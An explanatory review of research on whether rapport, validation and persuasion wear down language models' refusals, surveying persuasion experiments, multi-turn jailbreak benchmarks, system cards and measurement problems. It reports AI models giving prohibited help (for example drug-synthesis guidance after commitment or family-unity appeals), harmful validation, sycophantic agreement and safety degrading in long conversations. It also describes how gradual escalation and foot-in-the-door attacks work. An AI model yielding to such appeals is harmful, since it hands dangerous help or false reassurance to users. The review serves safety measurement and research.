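# Can rapport, validation and counseling-style talk wear down a language model's refusals?

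## What is counseling-style talk, and what counts as a weakened refusal?

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which the companies behind them train to turn down certain requests. Here, a *refusal* means that a model declines a request, or the unsafe part of one, because of that safety training. A *jailbreak* is any input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse.

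*Counseling-style talk* is conversation that uses a counselor's methods: building trust, acknowledging feelings, gradually disclosing personal matters, and reframing a situation. People often talk this way with each other, mostly without training, and now do so with chatbots too. Whether such talk makes refusals give way is an empirical question, but it is hard to pose precisely because "give way" can mean several things.

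### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to continue enormous amounts of text. The resulting model is fluent but not very useful as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how a large pretrained model from Meta continued an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

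Developers then train the model further in three ways, according to Lambert. They show it examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. They collect human preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the chat model toward answers that score well. Finally, they reward it for answers that a program can check. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, so it is the most likely source of a chat model's obliging manner.

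OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that older models were trained either to comply fully or to refuse. GPT-5's training instead penalizes replies that break OpenAI's safety policies, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards safe replies for being helpful. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the exact settings needed to ignite fireworks. The older model o3 treated the request as benign and answered in full, while GPT-5 declined to give the settings and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A researcher who counts only flat refusals will misclassify a reply like GPT-5's.

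According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, software that talks to Claude sends the full conversation history with every request by default. The model computes each reply from that whole history, including any earlier personal disclosures and kind words. *Rapport* with a model therefore need not mean anything more than a pattern in that text. Experimenters can also keep the last message the same and change only what comes before it.

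### What counselors do

Rapport between people is a sense of mutual trust and ease, and counselors build it largely by listening. In reflective listening, the counselor guesses the meaning behind a client's statement and tells the client the guess. *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from SAMHSA, the US agency for substance use and mental health services, gives the example of a client who drinks out of loneliness. The counselor considers what "lonely" might mean for this person, suggests that making friends is hard, and lets the client correct the guess if it is wrong.

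This is a skill, and practice alone may not teach it. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 94 novice counselors practiced on simulated patients. Those who got no feedback became less empathetic, by about half a standard deviation, and ended well behind those who got it. One explanation the researchers offer is that the simulated patients reacted no differently to empathetic remarks, so the novices gave up on empathy and concentrated on solutions.

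*Validation* means acknowledging that a person's feelings make sense. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* describes it as "distinct from agreement or approval", and SAMHSA recommends reflective listening because it lets a counselor support a client without agreeing with particular statements. Dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people with severe difficulty managing emotion, uses the same distinction. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* pairs validation with a skill called "Check the facts", which teaches patients to separate a feeling from a conclusion, as in the thought "If I am angry, he must have done something wrong." A therapist can accept the anger and leave open whether he did something wrong.

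The line is less clear in practice than in the definitions. According to *The who and what of validation*, some psychotherapists describe validation as finding the truth in what people feel *and think*, and dialectical behavior therapists apply it to behavior as well, since a destructive habit may make sense given someone's history. But the therapist does not tell the patient that the belief is true or the habit is a good idea. A model that has learned the phrases of validation without this restraint will sound much like the therapist for most of a conversation.

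*Gradual disclosure* means revealing personal matters step by step, from impersonal facts to vulnerable feelings. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to enforce it in simulated smokers, because a model given a client's whole profile tended to reveal too much too early. The simulated clients disclose at most one new thing per turn, and only when the counselor asks about it. A counselor who keeps pressing for a commitment too soon loses the client.

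*Reframing* offers a different interpretation of the same facts. In SAMHSA's example, a client resents a husband's nagging about drinking, and the counselor suggests that he is worried but expresses it badly, which might change how the client judges him.

Motivational interviewing uses these methods to guide a person toward change. It grew out of alcoholism treatment, and the psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983. *Supporting and Non-Stigmatizing Communication in the Process of Weight Change* describes it as collaborative, person-centered and goal-oriented. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* explains its two parts for crisis counselors: a relational part, which establishes rapport and avoids pressure, and a technical part, which helps an ambivalent person reach a decision. Suppose a client doesn't want to quit drinking completely. The counselor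 doesn't argue and agrees that nobody else can make the decision, but also listens for any remark in favor of change and reflects it back. The counselor never calls the drinking harmless. SAMHSA cites an analysis of more than 200 randomized trials that found the method effective for substance use disorders.

So a trained person can be warm and decline to argue while still steering the conversation toward a goal. The comparison with a chatbot is limited, though, because a motivational interviewer works toward something the client at least partly wants, and SAMHSA states that a goal does not count until the client adopts it. A model that refuses a request may have to resist everything the user wants from it.

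### Who plays the counselor, and whether anyone means harm

In counseling-style talk, the user usually confides and the model responds as a counselor would, but the roles can be reversed, with the user as therapist and the model as client. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) ran 525 sessions of the reversed kind with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Claude repeatedly declined to be the client. When the therapist's style was warm, 80% of sessions produced anxiety-questionnaire scores that would count as moderate or severe in a person. A cognitive-therapy style produced such scores in 96% of sessions, and neutral and boundary-setting styles produced them in none.

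Removing the earlier conversation, however, barely changed how often the models returned to their main themes of training, punishment and replacement, so those themes at least did not depend on a relationship built up over time. The experiment measured how models describe themselves, so it is relevant to persona drift, a model's movement away from its trained default character. It does not show whether the same models would have refused less.

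Conversations also differ in the user's intent. In an attack study, a researcher or an automated program tries to make the model fail and adjusts its approach until it does. Most people who confide in a chatbot aren't trying to make it fail, but the conversation can still go wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that adversarial testing often serves as an existence proof, meaning it shows that a failure can happen. It doesn't measure how often a grieving person would encounter that failure in ordinary use. A low failure rate among ordinary users also reveals little about what a determined user could get the model to do.

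### Three failures that look alike

The first, *prohibited help*, is a weakened refusal in the strict sense. For example, a user asks a model to forge a doctor's note to get out of a meeting, and the model declines. The next day the user chats with it for an hour about a lonely winter, makes the same request, and gets the note.

*Harmful validation* is a supportive reply that endorses a dangerous belief, plan or act. *Do No Harm* (2026) calls this "toxic empathy." Suppose a heartbroken user plans to drive eleven hours overnight, without sleep, to return a scarf, and the model calls this a beautiful gesture. The user didn't ask for forbidden information and the model didn't provide any, but it should have objected to the plan while acknowledging the user's sadness.

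Another behavior is *agreement with false claims*. For example, a user fondly mentions that a late grandfather always said the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, and the model agrees that it is, even though it answers correctly when asked without the story. Researchers treat this as a form of *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear. It may not break any safety rule.

A single reply can show one of the three without the others. For example, a model might withhold dangerous instructions but praise the plan they were meant for, and a test that checked only for instructions would count that as a successful refusal. Similarly, evidence that friendly talk makes a model more likely to agree with a user about facts does not by itself show that such talk gets the model to provide prohibited help.

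### Counting failures

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts in which a judge rules that the model gave a prohibited or unsafe response. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If a request succeeds 1% of the time on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They found a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one, so the two success rates were not comparable.

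Studies of *multi-turn* conversations, which span several exchanges, face the same problem. A twenty-turn conversation gives a model twenty chances to produce a bad reply, while a single-turn test gives it one. If any bad reply counts as a failure, the longer conversation is more likely to produce one, even if warmth has no effect.

The test requests can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 160 supposedly harmful requests in one widely used comparison included questions about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which did not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

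The judge is usually another language model, because reading thousands of replies by hand is expensive. Judges make two kinds of mistake, and both feed into the result. If *a* is the true failure rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real failures the judge catches) × *a* + (share of safe replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true failure rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system. In the same way, a judge that makes different errors on gentle replies than on brisk ones could create a false effect of rapport or hide a real one.

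Automatic judges can be wrong about whether a reply is harmful, and tone can affect their judgments. In the audit reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labelers read 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Other judge models were on average only slightly better than chance at telling those 1,437 from the rest. The sample was hard, since it excluded both flat refusals, which any judge gets right, and harmful replies that the first judge had missed. The audit's attacks did not include emotional conversations, but the paper cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

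Using human experts as graders doesn't fully solve the problem, especially for harmful validation, where the grader must decide whether a reply pushed back. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) asked five licensed psychologists to label what therapists were doing at each turn of a conversation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.65 for reflecting and validating but only 0.34 for challenging a belief or assumption.

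### The question as a test

Stated so that an experiment could answer it, the question is whether the same final request gets a different answer because of the relationship built before it. The quantity of interest is a difference:

P(failure | request after counseling-style talk) − P(failure | same request after neutral talk).

The warm and neutral conversations have to use the same wording for the request, the same number of tries and the same standard for judging the responses. They should also be equally long, or length alone might explain a difference in refusals.

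Information is the hardest thing to hold constant between a warm conversation and a neutral one. People who open up also explain their circumstances, which can change what the right answer is. If someone mentions during a friendly conversation that they run licensed fireworks displays, the model may be using good judgment when it gives a fuller answer about fireworks. A difference in the answers can therefore count as an effect of rapport only if the neutral conversation contains the same facts without the warmth.

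## Do friendly and other social appeals make a model more willing to comply?

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, grouped the ways people persuade each other into seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. Liking is the closest to rapport, since people prefer to cooperate with those they like, and praise and similarity increase liking. Unity, a sense of shared identity such as belonging to the same family, is also close. In 2025 Cialdini and a group based mainly at the Wharton School tried all seven on a language model.

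In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each persuasion principle, they wrote one message that used it and a control message that didn't but was similar in length, tone and context. They ran 28,000 conversations, randomly assigning 1,000 to each combination of request, principle and message version. Another model judged whether each reply complied. On average, GPT-4o mini complied in 33.3% of conversations with the control messages and 72.0% of those with the persuasive ones.

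Praise for the model raised compliance with the insult request from 28.3% to 49.6%. It made no difference to the drug request, because the model already answered 99.9% of the time with the control message for liking. Oddly, the model answered the same drug request only 0.7% of the time when it stood alone as the control for commitment. The researchers intended neither control message to persuade, so incidental differences in wording changed the model's behavior about as much as their strongest appeal did.

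The effect was smaller in further tests. With more insults and more drugs, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 percentage points, down from 39. In a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, the model always complied without persuasion in 12 of 49 comparisons and never complied with or without it in another 10. In the remaining comparisons, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

### Three newer models

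The same group, joined by another Wharton professor, then ran a stricter test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all write out some reasoning before they answer. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, dropped the insult and asked only for help making regulated substances. They started from US government lists, tested every candidate, and chose six from different drug classes on which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This left room for persuasion to have an effect, but it also means the resulting rates do not show how often these models refuse dangerous requests in general.

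Each persuasive message again had a matched control. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, for a total of 126,000 (3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500). According to Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, they preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plan in advance.

Newer models often hedge, so a judge model graded replies on three levels: no compliance, partial compliance (some of the method, without details needed to carry it out) and full compliance. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, who checked 70 conversations. Dolan describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", which would include partial answers.

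Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control messages to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The table combines results from the three models.

| Principle | What the appeal relies on | Control | With appeal | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | having already agreed to something related | 47% | 83% | 36 |
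| Unity | shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | what other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | deference to experts | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | limited time or supply | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | praise and friendliness | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | returning a favor | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment accounted for about a third of the average effect. The other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average.

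### Is friendliness a strong lever?

On these figures, praise is a weak appeal. Because the control rates differ, it helps to compare odds, meaning the number of times a model complies for each time it doesn't. Praise multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.5, nearly as much as authority, which used an expert's name (1.6). Unity multiplied them by 2.7, and commitment, which relied on a previous agreement, by 5.5.

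Unity raised compliance much more than liking did, but the 2026 version of it involved little rapport in the counseling sense. The two messages described the same imagined scene, with no added warmth, but the person asking was a close relative in one and a stranger in the other. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that in one such comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% with the stranger to 66% with the relative.

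The 2025 version of unity was more like counseling-style talk. In both messages the user felt misunderstood by most people, and the persuasive one added that the user felt close to the model. Compliance rose from 2.1% with the control message to 46.5% with the persuasive one for the insult, and from 29.6% to 54.2% for the drug. This is the best evidence in either study that rapport-like wording can raise compliance a good deal, though it comes from one pair of messages and an old, small model. The control message also got an insult less often than the bare request, which succeeded 18.8% of the time. Those messages differed in other ways, but it would make sense for a model to be less willing to insult someone who seems sad.

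The table is not a reliable ranking of the principles, as Meincke and colleagues warn, because they wrote only one pair of messages per principle. With nine thousand conversations on each side, the study measures the effect of that pair very precisely but provides little evidence about how a different friendly message would have done. Jordan similarly argues that repeating trials adds less precision than using a wider variety of test items. Authority raised compliance by about 65 points in the 2025 study and by 10 in the 2026 one, which used different models, requests and wording. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which put models under pressure from simulated emergency-care patients, found almost no difference among five persuasion tactics. The models gave in 35.1% to 39.3% of the time, depending on the tactic, and none of the ten pairwise comparisons was significant.

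The 2026 figures come from messages that the researchers had adapted to the models, which is another reason to doubt that ordinary friendliness has even this much effect. The models sometimes identified the praise as flattery in their written reasoning. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects a tactic, so they had to make some of their appeals subtler. A user who is simply being nice hasn't made that adjustment, but also isn't using a tactic for the model to detect.

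### Why a small agreement leads to a larger one

Commitment was the most reliable principle in 2025 and had the largest effect in 2026. The researchers tested it through the *foot-in-the-door* effect, in which someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. Freedman and Fraser described it in people in 1966, and the usual explanation is that people want to act consistently with their past actions.

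The researchers first made a related request that the models would grant, then made the request they often refused. By then the conversation contained the model's own helpful answer to a similar question, so another helpful answer may simply have been the most likely continuation. This explanation doesn't require the model to have anything like a desire for consistency.

If so, the earlier agreement should need to resemble the later request, and general goodwill should not be enough. Jordan provides some evidence for this from nine models, including the three in the 2026 study. The final request was for a negative opinion about a real institution, which isn't dangerous but is something models often decline to give. In one condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question from the user on the same topic. Compliance with the final request then fell on all nine models, by 17.8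 points on average. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 29.8% to 0.3%.

Jordan interprets the experiment's wider results as the model staying consistent with its own previous reply. That interpretation fits here too, since a careful refusal to take sides follows naturally from a careful factual answer. The factual question wasn't friendly, so this result doesn't test rapport directly, but it does show that a smooth exchange beforehand doesn't always make a model more willing to comply.

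This matters for counseling-style talk because a long, supportive conversation contains many small agreements. If a model stops refusing by the end, the cause may be the related requests it has already granted, and the warmth may have contributed nothing. Attackers also escalate gradually over many turns without any warmth.

### Does lower status make a model more compliant?

People also defer to those who outrank them. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models play pairs of characters with unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher. One character asked the other for something from a standard set of requests that models should refuse, some as mild as a dirty joke. The researchers tested each pairing with the senior character making the request and then with the roles reversed.

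All six models complied more often when they played the junior character, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5 complied 7.4% of the time as the junior and 5.2% as the senior. These differences deserve some caution because they are small and human annotators disagreed with the judge model on about one in six of the conversations they checked. Compliance fell slightly as the conversations went on, while the gap between ranks hardly changed. Instructing GPT-5 not to show the effect reduced compliance to 0.3% and 0.2% in the two roles, but the same instruction had much less effect on the smaller open models.

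The experiment shows that a model's assigned place in a relationship can change its answer to the same request. It tests rank, though, which is almost the opposite of rapport, since the senior character needs no warmth to get a result.

### Human habits or a more plausible request?

Meincke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that models reproduce human patterns of compliance. The models' training text contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favors and being lenient with family, so a model that predicts such text well will learn that agreement tends to follow these cues. Training on human preferences may strengthen this tendency, because raters reward replies that seem polite and cooperative.

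The other possibility is that the wording makes the request look more legitimate. A question is less likely to lead to harm if it comes from a famous scientist, or if many people ask it for ordinary reasons. A model might be making that inference naively, since it can't check what the user says. In that case, the social feeling in the message has no effect, and the model complies because it gives the user's claims too much weight.

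For most of the seven principles, we can't separate these explanations, because the same words supply both a social cue and a reason to trust the request. Praise comes closest to a purely social cue, since a compliment reveals almost nothing about the user's intentions. It produced a 7-point increase, compared with 36 points for commitment. I would not put much weight on one pair of messages, but the result suggests that a good part of the 16-point average increase comes from something other than the social cue.

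Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people favored it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. That seems like a habit learned from people. However, the social-proof message in the 2025 study, which cited the behavior of other language models, still raised compliance with the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%.

Vijjini and colleagues compared two models before and after preference training and found no significant change in the effect of rank. They conclude that the effect comes mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself. However, both versions of each model had already been trained on example answers, so the comparison can't separate the influence of pretraining from that of the example answers.

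Jordan's main experiment fits neither explanation well. It tested the *door-in-the-face* technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for less. In the original 1975 study of people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. It raised Claude Opus 5's compliance from 29.3% to 65.8%, and three other Anthropic models also complied more. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 also complied less.

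If models simply copied people, they should all have moved in the same direction, so later training probably affects which human habits they keep. The legitimacy explanation doesn't fit Opus 5 well, because a request hardly becomes more respectable when the same user has just asked for something worse. Jordan also found that the technique did not significantly increase compliance with requests that the models had refused in public safety tests. The kind of help requested mattered far more. Rewriting 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic removed the refusal in 263 cases.

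A better experiment would vary warmth and information separately, with friendly and neutral users each giving either a reason for asking or none. The human-habits explanation would gain support if friendliness raised compliance even without a reason, and the legitimacy explanation would if only the reason mattered. Researchers could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to rate how legitimate each version of the request seems, then check whether compliance follows those ratings. Training small models on text with most of the flattery and favor-trading removed would test more directly where the habit comes from, but it would be expensive.

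Even that experiment would barely test rapport if the friendliness lasted only a sentence or two, as it did in the persuasion studies. The 2025 study used two turns for reciprocity and scarcity, but the researchers generated the model's first reply once and reused it in every conversation. The user never reacted to anything the model said, so nothing like reflective listening could take place. The small effect of a single compliment might grow over an hour of friendly conversation, or the model might become more likely to refuse as the compliments accumulate.

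## Does a long conversation weaken refusals by itself?

If a model refuses a request at the start of an hour-long friendly conversation and grants it at the end, the length of the conversation alone might explain the change. An hour of questions about spreadsheets might have had the same result.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The post gives no failure rate and does not explain the cause. It also concerns people in distress, who may have come to rely on ChatGPT by then, so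 the post doesn't separate the effect of length from that of rapport.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. The company built the test from real situations chosen because a model was likely to fail in them, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. It also compared models on hard conversations in which users asked for self-harm or suicide instructions. The October version of GPT-5 was safer, and its safety held up better over long conversations. This implies that the other models' safety declined more with length, which supports the August statement.

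A model can also fail in a long conversation without its refusals weakening. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something different after earlier signs of distress. The model should then be more cautious than it would be with the request alone. A model that judged each message separately would miss the connection, even though a long conversation could never weaken its refusals. OpenAI reports that new training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but doesn't give the starting rates.

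### Many turns are also many tries

The main objection to most evidence on long conversations is the number of tries they give the user. If a model gives a prohibited answer 5% of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one such answer in ten tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%, with no change in the model.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether its 95% is the share of replies that were safe or the share of whole conversations. If it is the share of replies, the same arithmetic implies that a conversation with ten risky moments would stay safe throughout only about 60% of the time. The model is much more reliable if 95% of whole conversations were safe.

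*AutoAdv* (2025), a study of an automated attack program, reports success rates of 35% in a single turn and 86% over five turns, and suggests that extended interaction erodes a model's defenses. But with five independent single-turn tries at 35% each, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵), slightly more often than the five-turn conversations did.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco reports similar gaps in newer models. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% in single-turn tests to 11.16% in multi-turn tests for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. About five independent tries at the single-turn success rate would produce the first increase, and about ten would produce the second. A multi-turn test can easily contain that many tries.

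The formula gives the most that identical, independent retries could add to a given average success rate. It assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but models comply with some prohibited requests fairly easily and with others almost never. At the extreme, a 5% average could mean that a model always complies with the same 5% of requests and always refuses the rest, so trying each request ten times would succeed no more often than trying it once. Real models are somewhere in between, so retries may explain only part of the gaps that AutoAdv and Cisco found. Attackers also reword their requests after a refusal, and better wording can raise the success rate even if the model's refusals haven't weakened.

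A more direct check is to calculate the failure rate at each turn, counting only conversations that haven't failed yet. This rate should rise if the model is weakening, but stay level or fall if the user is just getting more chances, because the easiest requests succeed early and leave the difficult ones. Suppose half of all requests have a 20% chance of getting past the model on every try and the other half have none. The failure rate is 10% on the first turn and only 2.4% on the tenth, even though the model hasn't become stricter. A rising rate would therefore be good evidence that extra tries aren't the only cause, although a user who escalates gradually or learns from earlier refusals could also produce one.

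*PsychJail* (2026) tested an attack program that uses psychological persuasion on four models, with 543 requests per model and up to five turns per conversation. Most successful attacks took only one turn, and the average was between 1.20 and 1.37 turns, depending on the model. Persuasion evidently didn't need a long conversation to work. But the training rewarded early success, which gave the program little incentive to learn a slower approach, so the result is a poor guide to how well one would work.

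In the same study, the model usually gave way on the first turn, so most of the later messages came after the attack had succeeded and can't have caused its success. If a long transcript contains forty warm messages and one prohibited answer, a researcher first has to check how many of those messages came before the answer.

### What the 2026 benchmarks hold constant

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, assembled 10,389 attacks of two to six turns each, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They trained language models to write the attacks, tested the attacks on several other models, and used the ones that worked reliably to train the attack-writing models further. On a small DeepSeek model, the finished set had a success rate up to 54% higher than the next best collection, and on GPT-4.1 mini it was up to 34.6% higher.

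This screening makes MultiBreak a stress test. It can show that a model is vulnerable to attacks that worked on other models, but not how often multi-turn attacks succeed in general, because the researchers discarded most of the attacks that failed. The benchmark reports success within one, five and ten trials, each a complete conversation, so it is clear how many attempts each rate allows.

Song and colleagues also chose the length of each new conversation at random, but they then selected for success, which undid the randomization. Testing the effect of length would require comparing how often short and long conversations worked among all those the writers produced, including the discarded ones. Even that comparison would be confounded, because longer attacks give the user more tries.

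Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed the retry objection more directly in *MT-JailBench*. Published attacks differ in how many turns they use, how often they retry, and how leniently a judge grades them. The researchers rebuilt five of these attacks from interchangeable parts, with separate parts for setting the overall strategy, writing the messages, revising a message after a refusal, deciding whether to continue or start again, and judging the replies.

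The researchers ran the attacks on a standard set of 159 harmful requests and gave every attack the same limits on turns, retries, total exchanges with the model and number of strategies. Some attacks lost much of their advantage under these limits. When the researchers graded the same outputs with different judges, the measured success rates changed substantially because the judges disagreed about when partial progress counted as success.

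Fixing the budget and the judge made it possible to measure the effect of each other part of an attack by replacing one at a time. The part that writes the messages accounted for most of the remaining variation, while the parts that revise messages and decide when to retry made a moderate difference. Combining strong parts of two attacks produced an attack that beat both on 19 of 21 models. So what the user writes matters a good deal even when every attack gets the same number of tries.

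Retries still mattered, because each one produced a somewhat different conversation and so another chance of success. If the other parts of the attack were good, retrying one fixed strategy could work about as well as inventing a variety of strategies. When an attack seems to work because it uses many clever approaches, much of its success may come from the number of attempts.

MT-JailBench compares attacks with one another. It doesn't compare a long conversation with a short one that ends in the same request. None of its parts isolates the effect of warmth either, so a friendly attack might do well because it is friendly or because its messages are well written in other ways.

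### A recent model over many turns

Developers now test long conversations separately before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes tests in which an older Claude model plays a user whose character, goals and tactics the company's experts specified. A conversation passes only if Fable 5.1 behaves appropriately throughout. The table shows the pass rates in two areas, for the model alone and with the standing instructions it gets on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

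| Area | Setting | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | model alone | 99.30% | 60% (±14) |
| Suicide and self-harm | claude.ai | 100% | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | model alone | 99.90% | 84% (±6) |
| Child safety | claude.ai | 99.98% | 100% |

The drop from 99.30% to 60% does not by itself show that the model's safety weakens over a long conversation, because a constant failure rate could also produce a score of 60%. A model that failed on 5% of its replies, no more often late than early, would pass 60% of ten-reply conversations.

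Fable 5.1 failed on only 0.70% of the single-turn suicide and self-harm requests, though. At that rate, a conversation would need about 73 replies before the pass rate fell to 60%, so having more chances to fail is unlikely to explain the drop by itself. The tests also used different requests and grading standards. A single-turn reply passed if it didn't facilitate harm, while the multi-turn test had its own rubric for appropriate behavior and used simulated users who steered the conversation toward a harmful outcome. Length may have contributed to the drop, but these figures can't show how much.

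In transcripts from several policy areas, Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, which can happen on the first turn of any conversation. They also found that it "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", which is what a weakening refusal would look like. Neither pattern was widespread, and the model still declined the most harmful steps even where it had engaged further than it should have.

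A long conversation is evidently much more of a problem for some configurations of a model than for others. In the claude.ai results, the same trained model's multi-turn pass rate for suicide and self-harm rose from 60% to 94% when Anthropic gave it a set of standing instructions. Cisco found something similar with another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast, whose multi-turn attack success rate was about 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on.

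The same Anthropic document describes a test in which persistence also achieved little. To help check Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, the security company Gray Swan had an automated attacker chat with the model about 200 harmful or potentially harmful questions. The attacker obtained useful information on two of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise separates jailbreak evaluations with fixed prompts from those with multi-turn conversations. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview* of the model, new training methods made it significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

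### The same request with and without a history

A study can avoid the retry problem by giving the model only one chance to answer the request being tested. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, used this design on five models from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google. They wrote 1,500 five-message conversations, each ending in a request that a model should refuse. Of these requests, 1,000 concerned illegal activities and 500 concerned offensive content. They sent each final request once at the end of its conversation and once on its own. A judge model graded the replies and agreed with human graders 98% of the time.

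The table gives the attack success rates in percent and the change, in percentage points, when the model had the earlier conversation.

| Model | Illegal: alone | Illegal: with history | Change | Offensive: alone | Offensive: with history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 33.5 | +32.8 | 88.0 | 97.4 | +9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 59.4 | +32.0 | 73.8 | 66.0 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 43.9 | +15.0 | 78.8 | 84.6 | +5.8 |
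| GPT-5 mini | 11.6 | 24.1 | +12.5 | 78.8 | 68.2 | −10.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8 | 14.4 | +2.6 | 71.2 | 80.8 | +9.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 | 1.7 | +1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On GPT-4o mini, the final request almost never succeeded without the earlier conversation, but succeeded a third of the time with it. Repeated tries can't explain the increase, since the model received the final request once in each condition. This is the best evidence among these studies that a conversation can weaken a refusal by changing how the model responds to the same words.

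The effect depends heavily on the model, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused nearly everything with or without a conversation history. Among OpenAI's models, a history raised the share of illegal-activity requests granted by about 32 percentage points in the two GPT-4o-generation models and by 15 points or less in the three GPT-5-generation models. GPT-5 still granted 43.9% of those requests at the end of a conversation, but it granted 28.9% even without one.

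A conversation history also made some models stricter. After a conversation, GPT-5 mini complied with offensive requests 10.6 percentage points less often, and GPT-4o 7.8 points less often. With 500 requests in each condition, differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. If length alone wore down safety training, compliance should not have fallen, so the content of the earlier conversation and how each model responds to it must matter too.

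Kumarappan and Mujoo built their conversations on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which a small agreement leads to a larger one. The messages stayed close to the subject of the final request and moved gradually toward it. They weren't warm or confiding. By the end, the conversation included a plausible purpose for the request and several of the model's own helpful answers on the same subject. The researchers also tested different versions beforehand and kept those that worked well, so the rates are higher than an arbitrary five-message conversation would produce.

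The experiment therefore measures the effect of one particular kind of conversation history compared with no history. A history of the same length about gardening might have had no effect. Because the experiment didn't include such a condition, the 32-point increase could come from length, escalation, the stated purpose, or the model's tendency to continue as it began.

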